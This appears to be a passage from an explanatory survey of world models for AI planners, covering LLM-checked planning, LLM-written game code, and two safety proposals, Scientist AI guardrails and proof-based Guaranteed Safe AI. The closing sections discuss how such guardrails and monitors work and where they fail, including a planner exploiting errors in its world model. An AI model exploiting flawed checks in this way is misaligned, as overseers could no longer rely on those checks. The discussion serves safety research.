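The agent trained on crossing layouts from left to right or right to left, with a new layout for every attempt. The tests used layouts turned by 90 degrees, at varying levels of difficulty. Selecting cells made no significant difference on the training tasks, but in the tests the agent with the selector succeeded more often than an otherwise similar agent that predicted from all 64 cells. Selecting four or eight cells worked best among the sizes Zhao tried (2, 4, 8 and 16). With 20 training runs per version, this is fairly good evidence for such worlds, where a step forward depends on little more than the cell ahead. The result may not carry over to a warehouse where one blocked aisle affects traffic in all the others.

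Only the predictions pass through the narrow set. The estimator, which scores how promising each state is, still reads all 64 cells. In unfamiliar layouts, the planner did significantly better when it explored moves in random order than when it used those scores to choose the order. This is consistent with the estimator generalising worse than the predictor, although Zhao didn't test an estimator with a narrower input.

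The selector also had to be trained together with the rest. Zhao first tried making a strict choice of cells before any prediction, but this failed. The model couldn't learn which cells mattered until it could predict how the world changes, and it couldn't learn to predict that without the right cells as input. The version that worked gives most cells a weight of exactly zero but lets training adjust the other weights gradually. Zhao also tried training the world model first and then freezing it, as Ha and Schmidhuber had done. That agent performed worse, probably because the frozen representation had never adapted to estimating how good a state is. Joint training helped the agent, but it also lets a code drift from any declared meaning.

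### A small model that checks a language model

Language-model planners usually predict the results of their own actions, and may fail to open a door but continue as if it were open. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) adds a small separate world model that checks these predictions, and calls the method Hybrid-WM.

The interface between the two is typed. A task is a network of items such as the steps of a workflow, and each item has one of five statuses: pending, active, completed, failed or skipped. The small model predicts the result of every available action, along with its validity, risk and value. It sends the language model the actions with the highest predicted value and those with the highest predicted risk. The language model then picks an action and states which items it expects to change. A program compares the two sets of expected changes:

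$$C=\frac{\text{items that both expect to change}}{\text{items that at least one expects to change}}.$$

If the language model expects items P, Q and R to change and the small model expects Q, R and S, they share two of the four items, so $C$ is 0.5. High agreement lets the action go ahead, moderate agreement raises its estimated risk, and low agreement sends it back for revision. The formula misses some disagreements because it counts only which items change. If one model expects Q to be completed and the other expects it to fail, they still count as agreeing about Q.

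| Test | Success, language model alone | Success, with checker | Wrongly predicted statuses, alone | Wrongly predicted statuses, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated language model, four kinds of task | 66.8% | 83.8% | 20.5% | 7.9% |
| Live GPT-4o-mini, the same four kinds | 100% | 100% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| Live GPT-4o-mini, tracing links in a knowledge graph | 83.3% | 87.2% | 88.8% | 79.7% |

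The large gain in success comes from a program that imitates GPT-4o-mini. In the live runs on the same kinds of task, the language model completed every task without help, so the checker could only improve the model's predictions. It did so, but used 20% more tokens. In the knowledge-graph test, the gain in success was real but small, and token use rose by 75%.

In the simulations, the checker's accuracy hardly affected the success rate. A small model whose predictions were right 69.8% of the time led to 77.7% success, and one that was right 99.5% of the time led to 76.9%. Perhaps a rough check is enough to make a planner reconsider, or the imitation may not respond to bad advice as a real language model would. Song and Cai trained all their checkers on correct records of what each action does, which would be harder to collect in a warehouse.

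### World models written as programs

A world model can also be a set of written rules. The warehouse robot's rule for picking up a box might have two conditions (the robot is beside the box and its gripper is empty) and one effect (the gripper holds the box). A planner can use such rules to find a sequence of actions that gets the box to the loading dock, and a technician can read every step.

Language models can now write such world models as ordinary code. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), an overview of the field, points out that this separates writing the world model from running it. The program gives the same answer each time, and people can inspect, replay and verify it without the language model. Some language models write state machines or formal planning rules like those in the warehouse example, and others write complete simulators.

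For games, the planner queries the program through a fixed set of calls, which *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists. In Connect Four, where two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, the answers need very few bits:

| Call | Answer | Largest width in Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| `apply_action` | The position after a given move | 67 bits |
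| `get_legal_actions` | Which columns still have room | 7 bits |
| `get_current_player` | Whose turn it is, or that the game is over | 1.6 bits |
| `get_rewards` | Win, loss or draw | 1.6 bits |
| `get_observations` | What a player can see, which here is the whole board | 67 bits |

The interface is 67 bits wide because there are 42 cells, each with three possible contents. A planner makes thousands of these calls before each move, so the total number of bits is large, but a log can record every call in a form that people understand. The planner is usually Monte Carlo tree search, an ordinary program that tries many sequences of moves and concentrates on the most promising. Once the language model has written the code, no trained network has to run during play, so neither side of the interface is an opaque module.

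### What the programs got right and wrong

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and records of five plays of that game. Gemini wrote the world model in Python. Software then turned each recorded move into a test of whether the program, given the position and the move, produced the right next position, legal moves and score. When a test failed, Gemini received the error message and revised the code, with a limit of 500 calls.

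The team had invented four of the ten games, so Gemini couldn't have seen code for them. In the five games without hidden information, including a generalised form of chess, the method produced accurate programs. A planner using these programs played about as well as one that had the true rules, and in all five games it beat Gemini choosing its own moves. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the comparison on a small scale, with experiments that cost about two dollars in total. In Connect Four, a language model wrote a program that passed all its tests, and a tree search using that program beat the model by 29 games to 1.

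Games with hidden cards are harder because the planner also has to guess what those cards are. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini write a second program that proposes a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards, to fit what the player has observed. The world model replays this history, and a test checks whether the replay produces the same observations. Passing the test shows that the guess is possible, but not that it is likely.

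The method failed on gin rummy, whose scoring has several stages. After all 500 calls, the program still got many moves wrong, and Lehrach and colleagues report its accuracy on new games as 79% in their text but 75% in their table of results. Only about half of its guesses about hidden cards fitted the observations, and only about 10% did when the training records left out the hidden cards. The planner still beat Gemini at gin rummy, which Lehrach and colleagues attribute to Gemini's very weak play, including many forfeits. In their main tests, where the training records included hidden cards, the planner lost to Gemini only at Hand of war, one of the invented games.

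Passing every test doesn't make a program correct either. The program for Bargaining, a negotiation game, passed all the tests from its five recorded games but was wrong on 1.7% of the moves from new games. Even a much lower error rate can matter if the errors fall in decisive positions. Suppose a Connect Four program wrongly counts three discs on one diagonal as a win. Tree search looks for positions that the program scores as wins, so it will steer towards that diagonal, much as the Doom controller steered towards movements that stopped the fireballs. A narrow, fully typed interface doesn't prevent this, but it does let a technician replay the game, find the faulty line, correct it and add a test, which nobody could do with Ha and Schmidhuber's hidden state.

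All these games have written rules and exact positions, which a warehouse lacks. Lehrach and colleagues leave games with images or free text to future work. *Code World Model* (2026) combines the two kinds of model. A coding agent keeps the state of a visual world in a program, and a trained video model turns that state into realistic images. A robot needs the opposite conversion, from images to state, so an error such as omitting a pallet would enter the state before the program ran.

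### Scientist AI

Two safety proposals divide the work in a similar way but need far more ambitious world models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model generates theories to explain the available data, and a separate inference machine takes a question and uses the theories to return a probability. Ideally, the theories are written in natural language, so people can read what an answer depends on.

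One proposed use is as a guardrail for another AI system. Before the warehouse robot takes a route, the guardrail would estimate the chance that someone gets hurt, and block the route if the chance is too high. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to the theory that the forklift driver has seen the robot, in which case the risk is 0.1%, and 30% to the theory that the driver hasn't, in which case the risk is 2%. The combined risk is $0.7\times0.1\%+0.3\times2\%=0.67\%$. With a limit of 0.5%, the guardrail blocks the route, though it would have allowed it if it had used only the more likely theory. Keeping several theories also makes it harder for a planner to exploit a mistake in one of them.

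One objection is that anyone can turn a system that answers questions into an agent by asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail limits what other systems do, but it can't stop the people who control Scientist AI from using it this way. Neural networks would also produce both the theories and the probabilities, so even if a theory is readable, the answer may not have followed from it, and training could change what the theory's words mean. Bengio and colleagues reply that a suitable training objective has the correct probabilities as its optimum, so more computation should bring the system closer to them. This would make the answers more accurate, but it might not keep the theories readable. The paper is a research plan and reports no test of a complete system. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the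 idea.

### Plans that come with a proof

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call for a stronger guarantee than a probability from a trained network. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The planner can be opaque because it must output a proof along with its plan, and a fairly simple program can check the proof. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

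In the warehouse, the world model might include a maximum forklift speed of 5 metres per second, and the specification might require that the robot never be in a forklift's path. To prove that a two-second crossing is safe, the planner would have to show that every forklift is more than 10 metres away. The proof holds whatever a driver does within the maximum speed, so nobody has to predict the driver's actions.

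Critics object that nobody can write an accurate formal model of the open world, and that a proof based on a wrong model guarantees nothing. A proof about a gin rummy strategy would be worth little if it relied on Lehrach and colleagues' faulty program. Supporters answer that the model can allow for a range of possibilities wide enough to include the truth, as the speed limit does, without predicting exactly what will happen, and that engineers can begin with restricted settings. A monitor can also compare the model with what happens and hand control to a simple backup system when the two differ.

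This reply is convincing for a closed warehouse, although the robot will lose time waiting for many forklifts that were never going to come near it. It is less convincing for events that the model has no terms for. If a pallet slides off a shelf and the model has no rule for falling objects, the proof remains valid, but the monitor can react only once the pallet is falling.
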